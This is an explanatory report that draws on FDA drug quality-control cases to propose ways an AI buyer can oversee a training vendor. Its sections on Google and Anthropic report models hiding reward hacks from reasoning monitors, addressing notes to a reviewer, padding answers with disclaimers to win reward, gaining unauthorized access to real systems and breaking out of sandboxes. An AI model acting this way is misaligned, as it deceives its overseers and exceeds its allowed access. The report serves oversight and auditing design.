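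In an FDA example, a drug must test between 90% and 110%. The first test gives 89.5%, and seven retests give between 98.8% and 99.1%. The quality unit might release this batch, but only after a full investigation has found nothing wrong in the laboratory, the production records or the other tests.

### How many retests are fair?

Rerunning a test is often the easiest response to a failure, and the easiest to abuse. Suppose a bad model passes an evaluation 20% of the time because its answers vary from run to run. Its chance of passing at least once is 67% in five attempts (1 − 0.8^5) and 89% in ten. If Quillon sends Fernhill only the passing result, a bad model will probably look good.

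FDA calls retesting a product until it passes "testing into compliance". Retesting was a main issue when the government took the drug maker Barr Laboratories to court in 1992. The government argued that every out-of-specification result was a batch failure, while Barr said a batch had failed only if further tests confirmed the result. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (Wolin, 1993), the judge took a position between the two. One failing result does not necessarily mean the batch has failed, but the company must start investigating before it retests, and the investigation can't consist mainly of retesting.

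FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993) lists the limits that followed from the ruling. A company must decide in advance when it will stop testing and judge the product. It can't run two more tests and release the batch on the average of three. It also can't rely on a fresh sample unless it has evidence that the first was unrepresentative or badly prepared. The court ordered Barr to recall one batch released on averaged results. FDA told its inspectors that the ruling was not binding precedent, but its current guidance sets similar limits and asks companies to specify the maximum number of retests in writing.

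The current guidance uses two sets of results to show the problem with averages. Both average 90%, the lowest acceptable value. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% tend to confirm the original failure, whereas 80%, 85% and 105% vary so much that the test itself may be unreliable.

These limits suit chemical tests, which should give nearly the same answer each time. Model evaluations vary more, like tests that use living microbes, for which official US drug standards recommend averaging the results. FDA also lets a company combine several runs into one result if the written method specifies how many runs to do and how much their results may vary.

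Fernhill could therefore define one result as five complete runs and require at least four passes. The bad model would then get through 0.7% of the time instead of 67%, with the same number of runs, because Fernhill would count all five. A good model that passes 95% of its runs would get through 98% of the time.

Strict limits could also discourage testing. Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented* reports that Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, warned that companies might cut back on extra tests for fear that inspectors would misread the results. Quillon might do the same if every poor score during early experiments led to a formal investigation. The agreement could reserve the full procedure for tests used to decide whether to continue training or release the model to users, and require Quillon only to log the others.

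### Google's misplaced penalty

Some training faults never produce a failing score. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) includes an example from a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to a model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks also increased by 26%, a run that began with 100 hacks would end with 126, and the number the model didn't mention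 would rise from 11 to 46.

Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the effect on a large model could be bigger or smaller.

Suppose Quillon had made this mistake while training a model for Fernhill. If Quillon's weekly report counted mentions of shortcuts, Fernhill would have seen them fall by 61% and might have taken the drop as a success. No result would have crossed a limit, so nobody would have started an investigation. Quillon would have needed to tell Fernhill that the penalty had been applied to text it should not have covered. Quillon could have recognized this as a deviation only if the approved plan specified which text the grader may read.

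### Anthropic's three discarded days

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the habit to training environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments.

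Unlike a drug maker, who can't unmix a bad batch, an AI developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. This helps only if the checkpoint predates the problem. An engineer at Quillon could run the same 500 tasks on each saved checkpoint, count the unprompted notes to reviewers, and restart training from a checkpoint saved before the count began to rise.

The two incidents also call for different checks. Wolin divided the causes of failing results into laboratory errors, mistakes by people or machines during production, and faults in the process itself. Google's penalty looks like a mistake in carrying out the plan, so an investigator would check other runs that used the same settings. Anthropic's environments rewarded the wrong behaviour even when everything ran as intended, so an investigator would check every model trained in them.

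By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, much as Google's had. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

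If a vendor had run this training, the buyer might never have heard about the three discarded days. The finished model would have been trained from a clean checkpoint, and the vendor could easily regard the rest as scrap. Hourly hashes would show that the run had returned to an earlier step, but not why. The buyer would still have a reason to ask, because an earlier model it was already using might have been trained partly in the same environments.

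### Did the repair work?

Drug makers call the repair stage corrective and preventive action, or CAPA. Fernhill would first withdraw the checkpoint. Its corrective action would be to delete the rule about calm answers and collect the affected ratings again. As a preventive action, it might have an emergency doctor test all new rating instructions on ten hard cases before the nurses use them. A few months later, someone would need to check whether these steps had worked.

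FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-17* (2025) describes a contract laboratory, Rhyz Analytical Labs, that never did this last check. In at least five investigations of failed microbial tests, the lab blamed "unknown laboratory error" and proposed to look for sources of contamination and retrain its analysts. It also relied on retests without first looking properly for the contamination. If a company keeps proposing the same repair for the same fault, the repair probably isn't working.

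Anthropic had a recurring fault too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes the company for training more than once on its models' written reasoning (the "CoT", or chain of thought). It suggests that reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received would probably have revealed the fault, which affected 8% of environments. If the samples covered the environments evenly, the chance of missing it would be 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. Redwood admits it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic, but a buyer could ask any vendor to read samples in this way.

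Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Sometimes a developer can't establish the cause. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

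Anthropic suspected that reward hacking in training had contributed to the July incidents, so it trained a model on 80 of its own environments that allowed hacking. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's production models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that bad environments can cause such behaviour, but it can't establish that they caused the incidents. In September, Anthropic reported that it could not identify a single root cause, and that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

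Better methods for explaining failures may come. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. For now, a buyer should give an unexplained failure full weight in the release decision, as FDA does.

### What should a vendor report, and how soon?

Contract laboratories have to tell their customers about failures. In *Warning Letter 320-26-53* (2026), FDA reminded the laboratory Microbiological Testing & Consulting to inform all its customers of any out-of-specification results or significant problems in testing their drugs. If an approved drug fails a test after reaching the market, the drug company has three working days to alert FDA, unless it finds within that time that the result was invalid. It sends a follow-up report when the investigation ends.

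AI developers can raise an alarm faster than this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced monitoring tools to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity. The tools trigger an automatic pause if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time.

Fernhill and Quillon could use both examples to write their own rule:

| What happened | When Quillon tells Fernhill | What the first notice contains | When Quillon tells other customers |
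|---|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a system outside its environment | Within 30 minutes, with training paused | What the model did and which systems it reached | The same day, if they use the same environment |
| The data, grader or settings differ from the approved plan | The same day | The training steps affected and every checkpoint saved since | Within three working days, unless Quillon rules out a shared cause |
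| A checkpoint fails an agreed test | The same day | Every result so far and the checkpoint's hash | Within three working days, unless Quillon rules out a shared cause |
| Quillon discards part of a run because of the model's behaviour | Before training resumes | The warning signs, the steps discarded and any changes to the environments | Within three working days, unless Quillon rules out a shared cause |
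| A fault may affect a model already in use | Within an hour | The versions affected and any known harm | The same day, if their models may have the fault |

The first notice doesn't need to explain the cause. Wolin gave companies 30 business days to complete an investigation, and FDA's 1993 guide gives them 20. Both are long for fine-tuning, since Quillon could train several more models in a month. Fernhill might allow ten business days for the investigation and release nothing from the run until it has read the report.

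Deciding when to warn other customers is harder. If Quillon waits until it is certain of the cause, they will go on training with a faulty grader, but if it passes on every suspicion, they may stop reading its warnings. Quillon has three days to rule out a shared cause, and if it can't, it has to send the warning. This limit follows FDA's approach to drugs already on the market.

Quillon could still avoid reporting a fault by dismissing the warning sign as a false alarm, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did. It should therefore send Fernhill a weekly list of the warnings it dismissed, with its reasons, and Fernhill's quality unit should investigate a few of them itself.

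## What do data-integrity warning letters show?

A company can only investigate a failure that somebody recorded. If Quillon deleted a failing score before Fernhill saw it, neither company's quality unit would have anything to investigate. Data integrity is FDA's term for the completeness, consistency and accuracy of records, and in its warning letters the agency describes in detail how drug companies have failed to maintain it.

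### Tentamus: results in the garbage

Tentamus India is a contract laboratory in Hyderabad that tests drugs for other companies, much as an outside evaluator tests models for their developers. FDA inspected it in August 2025 and reported its findings in *Tentamus India Private Limited MARCS-CMS 720463* (2026). As the inspection began, the investigator saw the company trying to remove two large garbage bags. The bags held torn instrument results, lists of unidentified numbers, and spreadsheets from a study meant to show that an impurity test worked. The study's official record contained only handwritten values because the original data were in the bags.

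Staff also wrote results, changes to methods and descriptions of deviations in personal diaries. Tentamus had no procedure for controlling the diaries or keeping what was in them.

In September 2023 the laboratory reported that the microbes in one sample were "too numerous to count". Later that month, and again in November, it issued revised reports for the same sample and test date with a passing count. It had not investigated the change or documented a reason for it. Tentamus told FDA that its customer had directed it not to investigate because the testing was "for informational purposes only". FDA answered that an agreement with a client does not override the laboratory's own duties, and that Tentamus still hadn't explained the passing results.

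Fernhill and Quillon could create the same loophole if they fully investigate only release tests. Quillon might see a bad score and then call the test exploratory. To prevent this, the two companies would have to label each test as release or exploratory before it starts.

On the first day of the inspection, the investigator saw the laboratory manager sign records and backdate them to 6 March, more than five months earlier. Five blank maintenance forms already had a signature and a January date in the space for the person who did the work. FDA had cited the laboratory for late or misdated records at several earlier inspections.

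Tentamus had found some of its own problems. According to an internal audit form from July 2025, nobody could find a set of microbe samples that were listed in the logbook as being in an incubator. But the form was unofficial, so the finding never reached the quality unit's list of faults to fix. The company first denied using such forms, then said it had last used them a year earlier. The investigator found eight in the microbiology manager's office, and the manager said senior management had told him not to discuss audits with FDA. Limiting an inspector's access is a separate ground for treating drugs as adulterated, and FDA applied it to the drugs Tentamus had tested.

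### Intas: acid, aborted tests and a missing batch

The Indian drug maker Intas received two warning letters in 2023, about different plants. The first, FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 652067* (2023), followed an inspection in late 2022. Investigators found torn records under a stairwell, in a scrap room and on a truck outside. An analyst had poured acetic acid into a bin of printouts from a laboratory balance. A colleague who had seen the analyst destroy other printouts told the laboratory's managers on the day the inspection began, but Intas waited six days to investigate.

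An analyst testing amitriptyline tablets had weighed the same samples several times. He told the investigator that he hadn't reported all the results.

Staff had also aborted hundreds of chromatography sequences in less than three years. A sequence is a queue of samples that an instrument separates and measures. It can stop for an innocent reason, such as a leak, but an analyst who sees a bad result developing can also stop it before it produces a final number. Intas had looked into each case separately, but FDA objected that the company had no adequate system for finding patterns among them.

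The plant checked its clean rooms for microbes by growing colonies on plates and counting them. An analyst counted two merged colonies as one on a plate for a batch of carboplatin, a cancer drug that ran short in the United States after the Intas findings. The written procedure required counting the colonies separately, and the laboratory's instrument later identified two species. FDA investigators caught miscounts by looking at plates soon after the analyst had read them. The plant had reported no result above its action limits in its cleanest areas for nearly three years.

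In production, an inspector watched an employee change the recorded time of an operation in the electronic batch record. An audit trail can reveal such a change, but the quality staff did not review audit trails when they reviewed batches.

Intas also left a failed batch out of the summary report on a study validating its process for making an injection. The batch, the fourth in the study, had too much of an impurity. An addendum included a fifth batch. Intas later rejected a commercial batch because of a high impurity result, so the fourth batch's failure may have been a sign of a real problem with the process.

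### Nine inspectors with the same numbers

At the second plant, the plant's inspectors checked vials of injectable drugs and recorded how many contained glass, fibres or other particles. Too many rejects in any category would trigger an investigation. FDA (2023) reported, in the inspection form it gave Intas in May, that the plant's inspectors crossed out counts that were over the limit and moved the rejects to another category or removed them. Intas's own inquiry found that they did this to avoid an investigation.

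Other records contained identical numbers from different inspectors. Employees said they had met and divided up what to write so that nobody would stand out, for example by reporting no rejects. The quality unit used these records to release batches to the American market.

FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 662868* (2023), the November warning letter, reports that at least nine inspectors did this. A simple calculation could have shown that the records were suspicious. If each inspector's vials contained an average of five defects of one kind, the chance that nine honest counts would all match is about one in 2.7 million. These records matched in every category.

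Intas told FDA that it had disqualified the inspectors and moved them to secondary packaging, where they would do no work covered by good manufacturing practice. FDA pointed out that good manufacturing practice also covers packaging.

### What FDA demands afterwards

Tentamus and Intas both promised new procedures, retraining and help from consultants. FDA called their replies inadequate, largely because they dealt with the cases its investigators had found and did not establish the extent of the problem.

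FDA asked both companies for a plan that covers every laboratory, manufacturing operation and computer system and gives a reason for anything it leaves out. It also asked for interviews with current and former employees, preferably conducted by a qualified outsider. Former employees may be useful because they no longer depend on the managers they describe.

An independent reviewer must then review the failures that the company dismissed. For Tentamus, these are all the out-of-specification results it had invalidated since 2022, including those from "informational" tests. The reviewer decides whether the evidence for each one showed a laboratory error. If it didn't, the company must look for a cause in production.

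The company also has to assess the danger to patients and describe what it is doing in the meantime, such as notifying customers or running extra tests. It must tell FDA whether the people responsible for the lapses can still influence its data. FDA wants a commitment to annual audits by a qualified consultant for at least two years after the repairs. The company must also tell FDA if it plans to hire a chief integrity officer to receive anonymous complaints. Under FDA's general guidance, companies may not handle a tip about falsified records informally.

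Fernhill could make most of these demands if it caught Quillon changing a test result. It could rerun its tests on every checkpoint Quillon delivered, but it couldn't recreate the nurses' original judgements. It would have to ask the nurses about them. Many would have left when the project ended, and a confidentiality agreement might stop them from talking. The quality agreement should therefore allow current and former raters to speak to Fernhill's investigator.

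Quillon might reply that the altered result belonged to another customer. Tentamus made a similar argument, that the torn documents did not concern drugs for the United States. FDA rejected it because the laboratory used the same procedures and equipment for every product. A vendor's other customers would have the same reason to worry.

### How common are these findings?

The best recent count comes from three industry consultants, Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu (2025). In *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance*, they reviewed 85 letters to makers of finished drugs, posted between January and early December 2025, and found data-integrity concerns in 15%, or about 13. The rate was 60% for Indian sites, 21% for Chinese sites and 10% for American ones.

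The striking Indian figure is based on a dozen letters at most. American sites received more than half of all the letters, so they account for about five of the 13 with data-integrity findings. FDA's *Chromatography Institute of America dba Compounder’s International Analytical Laboratory MARCS-CMS 708944* (2025) describes a testing laboratory in Colorado that had not restricted who could alter or delete its data. The laboratory blamed nine failed sterility tests on contamination by technicians, although its monitoring had found no microbes on the days in question. It then retested the products and recorded passing results.

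The trend is harder to interpret. RAPS's *Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021* reports an FDA official's count of 32 letters with data-integrity violations in fiscal 2019, 24 in 2020 and five in 2021. The official linked the drop to the fall in on-site inspections during those years. Investigators working by video call can't see physical evidence such as a truck full of torn records.

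The share of letters with such findings has probably fallen since the 2010s. IntuitionLabs cites independent analyses that found data-integrity language in roughly 80% of letters on drug manufacturing in fiscal 2016 and 57% in 2018, though these may not have counted the same way as the 2025 review. The share also depends on which companies receive letters. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 74 letters based on inspections in fiscal 2022 and 135 in 2025. Of the 2025 letters, 61 concerned over-the-counter products such as hand sanitizer, for which FDA often cites missing ingredient tests. More letters of that kind would lower the share even if falsification were as common as before.

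None of these figures measures how many companies falsify records, because FDA chooses whom to inspect and finds only some of the falsification. Still, *Data integrity is ‘biggest issue’ for drug, API firms during inspections* (Craven, 2024) quotes an FDA official who called data integrity the biggest issue investigators identify in the field. There isn't even a flawed count for alignment vendors, because nobody inspects them and publishes the results.

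### Five patterns

Similar conduct to that at Tentamus and Intas appears in other warning letters. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) listed unofficial tests, discarded results, batch records signed by people who hadn't done the review, and audit trails that companies switched off during inspections. Most such cases fit one of five patterns, each of which could also occur in model training.

| Pattern | Drug example | Counterpart in training | Status in AI | What would expose it |
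|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying | Intas analyst pours acid on printouts | Deleting transcripts that show bad behaviour | Conjecture | A copy that goes to the buyer during the run |
| Selecting | Intas omits a failed validation batch | Reporting the best of many versions | Documented | A count of every test started |
| Altering | Intas inspectors move rejects between categories | Relabelling dangerous answers as unclear | Conjecture | The first label, and a second reading by the buyer |
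| Backdating | Tentamus manager dates records five months early | Approving data after training on it | Conjecture | The time at which the record reached the buyer |
| Keeping unofficial records | Tentamus staff use personal diaries | Keeping the real rating rules in a private chat | Conjecture | Interviews with raters and engineers |

The four entries marked as conjecture come from comparing the two kinds of work. They describe what a vendor could do and are not accusations against any company.

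### The best of 27 models

The documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about two million of these contests. They found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found ten from Google between January and March 2025 and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, an AI company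 that competes on the same leaderboard.

The best of many scores, like the best of twelve checkpoints, may be partly due to luck, because each score depends on who happens to vote and what they ask. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

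The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues give the result of their simulation as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and found that it shrinks towards zero as people vote on the released model. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response to the simulation, also found negligible differences among 50 identical submissions.

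LMArena added, correctly, that the margins of error on the scores of 1069 and 1052 overlap. The margins were about 21 points either way, and if these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer can benefit from chance. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score on average about 20 points above its true level. More votes would narrow the margins and reduce this gain, which may explain much of the gap between the two sides.

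LMArena's answer is weaker for versions that really differ. A developer who tests 27 of them learns which one the site's voters like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena says it is good for developers to find their best models this way, but users benefit only if they want the same things as the voters. In April 2025, the site said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025).

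Willison was disappointed that the site's first response to the research did not address the problem of choosing the best score and quietly dropping the rest. The public could also have used the dropped scores to judge how consistently a developer makes good models.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and setting a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time. LMArena said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and were open to every developer. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Nobody in this dispute faked a vote or broke a law, but the case shows how a developer can mislead people by reporting a true score and leaving out the others.

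### Counting every test that starts

A buyer can't tell from a finished report how many tests the vendor left out. FDA recommends that drug companies issue blank laboratory forms in numbered sets and account for every form, including spoiled ones. It also expects companies to include aborted tests in the audit trail, and to investigate and justify them.

Fernhill could do the same by keeping its emergency questions on its own server, which would number each test when it starts. Suppose the server has issued 31 numbers by the end of the project, and Quillon reports 24 finished tests and five crashes, with an error log for each crash. Quillon would then have to explain the other two tests before Fernhill considered releasing the model.

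Leaving aborted tests out of a report can mislead readers even if nobody changes a score. Suppose a model gives the right advice 93% of the time and needs to score 95% on a 400-question test to pass. It would pass about 7% of full tests. Now suppose an engineer stops every test in which the model is below 95% after the first 100 questions. About 16% of the finished tests would pass, so a report that listed only those would make the model look more than twice as likely to pass as it is.

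Fernhill's server wouldn't count tests that Quillon ran with its own questions. To check for those, Fernhill could compare Quillon's logs with Quillon's computing bill. If Quillon paid for 640 hours of processor time and its logged training and tests account for only 590, the other 50 hours went to unlogged work. That work may have been an abandoned experiment, but Quillon should be able to identify it.

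### Logs the vendor cannot edit

The production employee at Intas could change a recorded time because the software accepted edits to a manual entry until someone saved it. FDA recommends giving control of a computer system to people who aren't responsible for the records in it. If Quillon followed this recommendation, the engineers who run the training couldn't edit or delete the training logs.

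A colleague with that power might still use it on their behalf. Hourly hashes would reveal a change but couldn't restore a deleted entry, so it would be safer to send each entry straight to storage that Fernhill owns. Quillon's program would be allowed to add entries there but not change or remove them. If an engineer later deleted Quillon's copy of an embarrassing transcript, Fernhill would still have its own.

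Fernhill's storage would also record when each entry arrived, which would make backdating much harder. A date in the vendor's files proves little, since even Git lets users choose the date on a change. If Quillon's approval of a dataset were dated 3 May but reached Fernhill on 20 May, after training had finished, Fernhill would ask why.

Tentamus's pre-signed forms need a different remedy, a digital signature that covers the hash of the completed record. Nobody can compute that hash before the record exists, so the form can't be signed in advance, though a person could still sign it without reading it.

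### Checking the judgement itself

FDA found the wrong colony count at Intas only because its investigators looked at the plates. A secure log would have preserved the error. For Fernhill, the equivalent check is to rescore a sample of Quillon's transcripts while Quillon's reviewers can still explain their decisions.

Suppose Fernhill allows at most 20 dangerous answers and 50 unclear ones in a sample of 1,000. Quillon's reviewers find 26 dangerous answers and 31 unclear ones. If they relabel seven of the dangerous answers as unclear, the new counts are 19 and 38. Both are within the limits, and the total is still 57. Fernhill would see the change if the log kept each reviewer's first label. Even without those labels, it might notice if Quillon repeatedly reported just under 20 dangerous answers.

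Fernhill should also define what counts as one failure. A reviewer who records a conversation with three dangerous answers as one failure has done much the same as the analyst who counted two colonies as one.

Falsified judgement has a partial precedent in AI. The contractor who told 404 Media about choosing answers at random was recording opinions that nobody held. That is closer to inventing data than to altering it, but Fernhill could look for both by comparing raters. For example, nurses who judge different questions should not produce identical totals week after week.

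Unofficial instructions are harder to find because they may never be stored in the vendor's systems. The FDA letter to the Colorado laboratory mentions a document called "Sample Prep Tips and Tricks", which staff used to prepare samples although the quality unit had never approved it. Raters could easily share similar instructions. One nurse might advise the others in a group chat to choose the calmer answer when unsure, and Fernhill would then buy ratings made under a rule it had never seen.

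Banning such notes would probably just make people hide them. Fernhill could instead give the nurses an official place to share advice, have a clinician review it every week, and add the good suggestions to the approved instructions. It could also ask a few nurses, away from their supervisors, what they look at when they can't decide.

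## Why do audits and inspections miss serious failures?

In drug manufacturing, an audit is usually a customer's examination of its contractor, and an inspection is a regulator's. Either can fail because the examiners don't see a fault, or because the work goes on after they see it. Both happened at a Baltimore factory that made Covid-19 vaccines, and more than 500 million doses went to waste.

### A mix-up in Baltimore

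In May 2020 the US government awarded the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions $628 million to reserve and expand its production lines for Covid-19 vaccines. Its Bayview plant in Baltimore would make the active material for Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's vaccines. Each vaccine uses a different modified virus grown in tanks of living cells, so a trace of one virus in the wrong tank can ruin a batch.

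Auditors and inspectors visited the plant many times before the mix-up came to light. The table lists the main examinations, based on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) and the subcommittee's earlier *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). BARDA is the federal agency that managed the contract.

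| Date | Who looked | What they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | BARDA | Substantial evidence of violations, and inadequate oversight by the quality unit | The government awarded the contract in May |
| April 2020 | FDA | Untrained staff, and poor separation of areas to prevent mix-ups | In June, FDA told Emergent it wasn't ready for commercial production |
| June 2020 | Johnson & Johnson, remotely | No formal strategy against contamination, and poor wiping-down of materials on their way to the weighing room | It signed a manufacturing agreement on 1 July and sent Emergent its written findings on 24 July |
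| June 2020 | AstraZeneca | Deficient contamination control and quality management | It accepted Emergent's plan for repairs, and production began in late July |
| June to July 2020 | BARDA | Three critical faults, including one in electronic records | The government added $30 million to reserve more capacity |
| September 2020 | FDA | Practices that still broke the rules | FDA gave Emergent a list of recommendations |
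| October 2020 | Johnson & Johnson | Mould, damaged floors and crowded equipment | Executives agreed in November to "move forward" |
| February 2021 | FDA | Practices that still broke the rules | Production continued |

The examiners saw that Emergent ran the plant badly, and Johnson & Johnson's auditors noticed a weakness close to where the contamination probably happened. But they could not have seen the exact route of contamination, because it didn't exist yet in June 2020.

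In a memo, *Assessment of certain Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine Batches* (Marks, 2021), Peter Marks, who headed FDA's centre for vaccines, explained how the contamination developed. At first, Emergent weighed Johnson & Johnson's ingredients inside Johnson & Johnson's own production area. In December 2020, as the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines both reached full production, Emergent began weighing ingredients for both in a shared room. AstraZeneca's area was also producing more waste, and from January workers carried it out daily along a path through the shared area. FDA concluded that the waste had most probably contaminated the liquid in which Johnson & Johnson's cells would grow.

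Emergent made the contaminated batch between 19 January and 21 February. FDA staff visited the plant from 9 to 11 February, while the batch was in production. Workers had weighed the ingredients for the suspect liquid on 4 February. On 8 February, the day before FDA arrived, Emergent changed the waste route and the movement of staff. Whatever the reason for the change, FDA staff saw a safer arrangement than the one that had probably contaminated the batch.

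Emergent also hid information. According to an outside consultant it had hired, employees removed yellow tags from two containers about an hour before FDA's tour on the last day of the visit. The tags marked a possible quality problem, and staff put them back that evening. A week earlier, Emergent had turned down repeated requests from Johnson & Johnson's quality staff to visit the plant before FDA did.

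Johnson & Johnson found the contamination through an ordinary product test, which gave an out-of-specification result on 5 March. Further tests pointed to AstraZeneca's virus. When FDA returned in April, it used evidence it hadn't relied on before. The inspection form, which the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published, describes security footage of workers dragging unsealed bags of waste past raw materials for the other vaccine. Badge records showed that one worker had entered both production areas on each of 19 days in about a month. The procedure required a change of clothes and a shower in between, but the logbook recorded this only once.

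In its own investigation, Emergent had not considered another worker, who entered both areas on 4 February and then weighed the ingredients for the suspect liquid. Cameras and badge readers had recorded all of this two months before FDA looked.

### Why production went on

Everyone involved was in a hurry because the world was short of vaccine. Marks told congressional investigators that FDA had given Emergent some leniency in February 2021, and said "shame on us" for assuming that an experienced manufacturer would manage. A halt would also have reduced the supply of usable vaccine. After testing, FDA cleared about 180 million doses that the plant had made before the April 2021 pause.

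The customers also treated plans to fix problems as if the problems were already fixed. On the day AstraZeneca signed its detailed contract, one of its employees wrote to Emergent that FDA had found the plant wasn't prepared, "and yet we will start commercial manufacture" very soon. In November, an outside consultant warned Emergent "very loudly" that some of its work broke the rules. Three days later, Johnson & Johnson's executives decided to go ahead, although their compliance director had doubts about the plant.

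The way Emergent was paid gave it little reason to slow down. The government paid it about $27 million a month to reserve capacity, whether or not it made anything. AstraZeneca paid more than $21 million for 18 batches that failed or that Emergent aborted. In June 2020, the executive in charge of manufacturing privately told a colleague that saying Emergent's quality group had room to improve was "a huge understatement". The next month, he assured AstraZeneca that he was confident in the plant's quality systems. In February 2021, Emergent's board gave him a special bonus of $100,000.

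Some warnings also failed to reach people who could act on them. Robert Kadlec, a senior health official, told investigators that nobody had informed him of the April 2020 findings before the government awarded the contract. Kadlec had been a paid consultant to Emergent before he joined the government.

The losses were far larger than the one contaminated batch, which was enough for up to 15 million doses. Emergent and its customers aborted or rejected about 240 million doses in late 2020 and early 2021, many because of microbes. Another 60 million expired in quarantine. FDA judged four more Johnson & Johnson batches unfit because Emergent had prepared their growth liquid under the same conditions as the contaminated batch's. The agency cleared two batches that Emergent had made before the waste began to pile up. A buyer could likewise reject every checkpoint that a vendor trained under the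 faulty conditions, even if only one has failed a test.

Production stopped in April 2021. In June, FDA found that the repairs were incomplete, and when it returned in July there was no production to observe. It did not object to a restart, and production resumed in August. FDA planned a full inspection for October but postponed it, and by May 2022 it had not returned. Meanwhile, regulators from Europe, Canada and South Africa found that the plant still did not comply. Johnson & Johnson eventually gave up on every batch made after the restart, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). That brought the total number of doses lost to about 525 million.

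Johnson & Johnson's auditors had known for almost two years that the contractor lacked capability, but the company moved to end the contract only after it learned about the tags. One of its representatives told investigators that hiding evidence "signaled a shift from capability to misconduct".

### What an inspector can't see on a visit

Emergent knew that FDA was coming and had prepared a briefing document by 2 September 2020 for a visit that began on the 21st. FDA announced all its inspections during the pandemic, but before that American plants had almost always faced surprise visits. Foreign plants usually got notice, sometimes up to 12 weeks, according to *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Several FDA investigators told GAO that notice made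 it harder to see how a plant operates on a normal day.

From January 2014 to August 2015, FDA cut the notice for inspections in India to one business day or less. It stopped partly because it had never set out how it would judge the results. Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) dates the agency's announcement of more unannounced visits abroad to 6 May 2025. The agency also promised clearer rules for refusing hotels and transport from the companies it inspects.

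FDA said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though the foreign plants had advance notice. So notice doesn't let a plant hide everything. But the figure doesn't show how much more FDA would have found without notice, because the foreign plants may have been worse to begin with.

Janet Woodcock, then FDA's top drug official, called surprise inspections a "trade off" because inspectors sometimes arrive at a plant that isn't operating and have nothing to inspect (Claims Journal, 2019). Announced visits can have the same problem, as FDA found at Bayview in July 2021.

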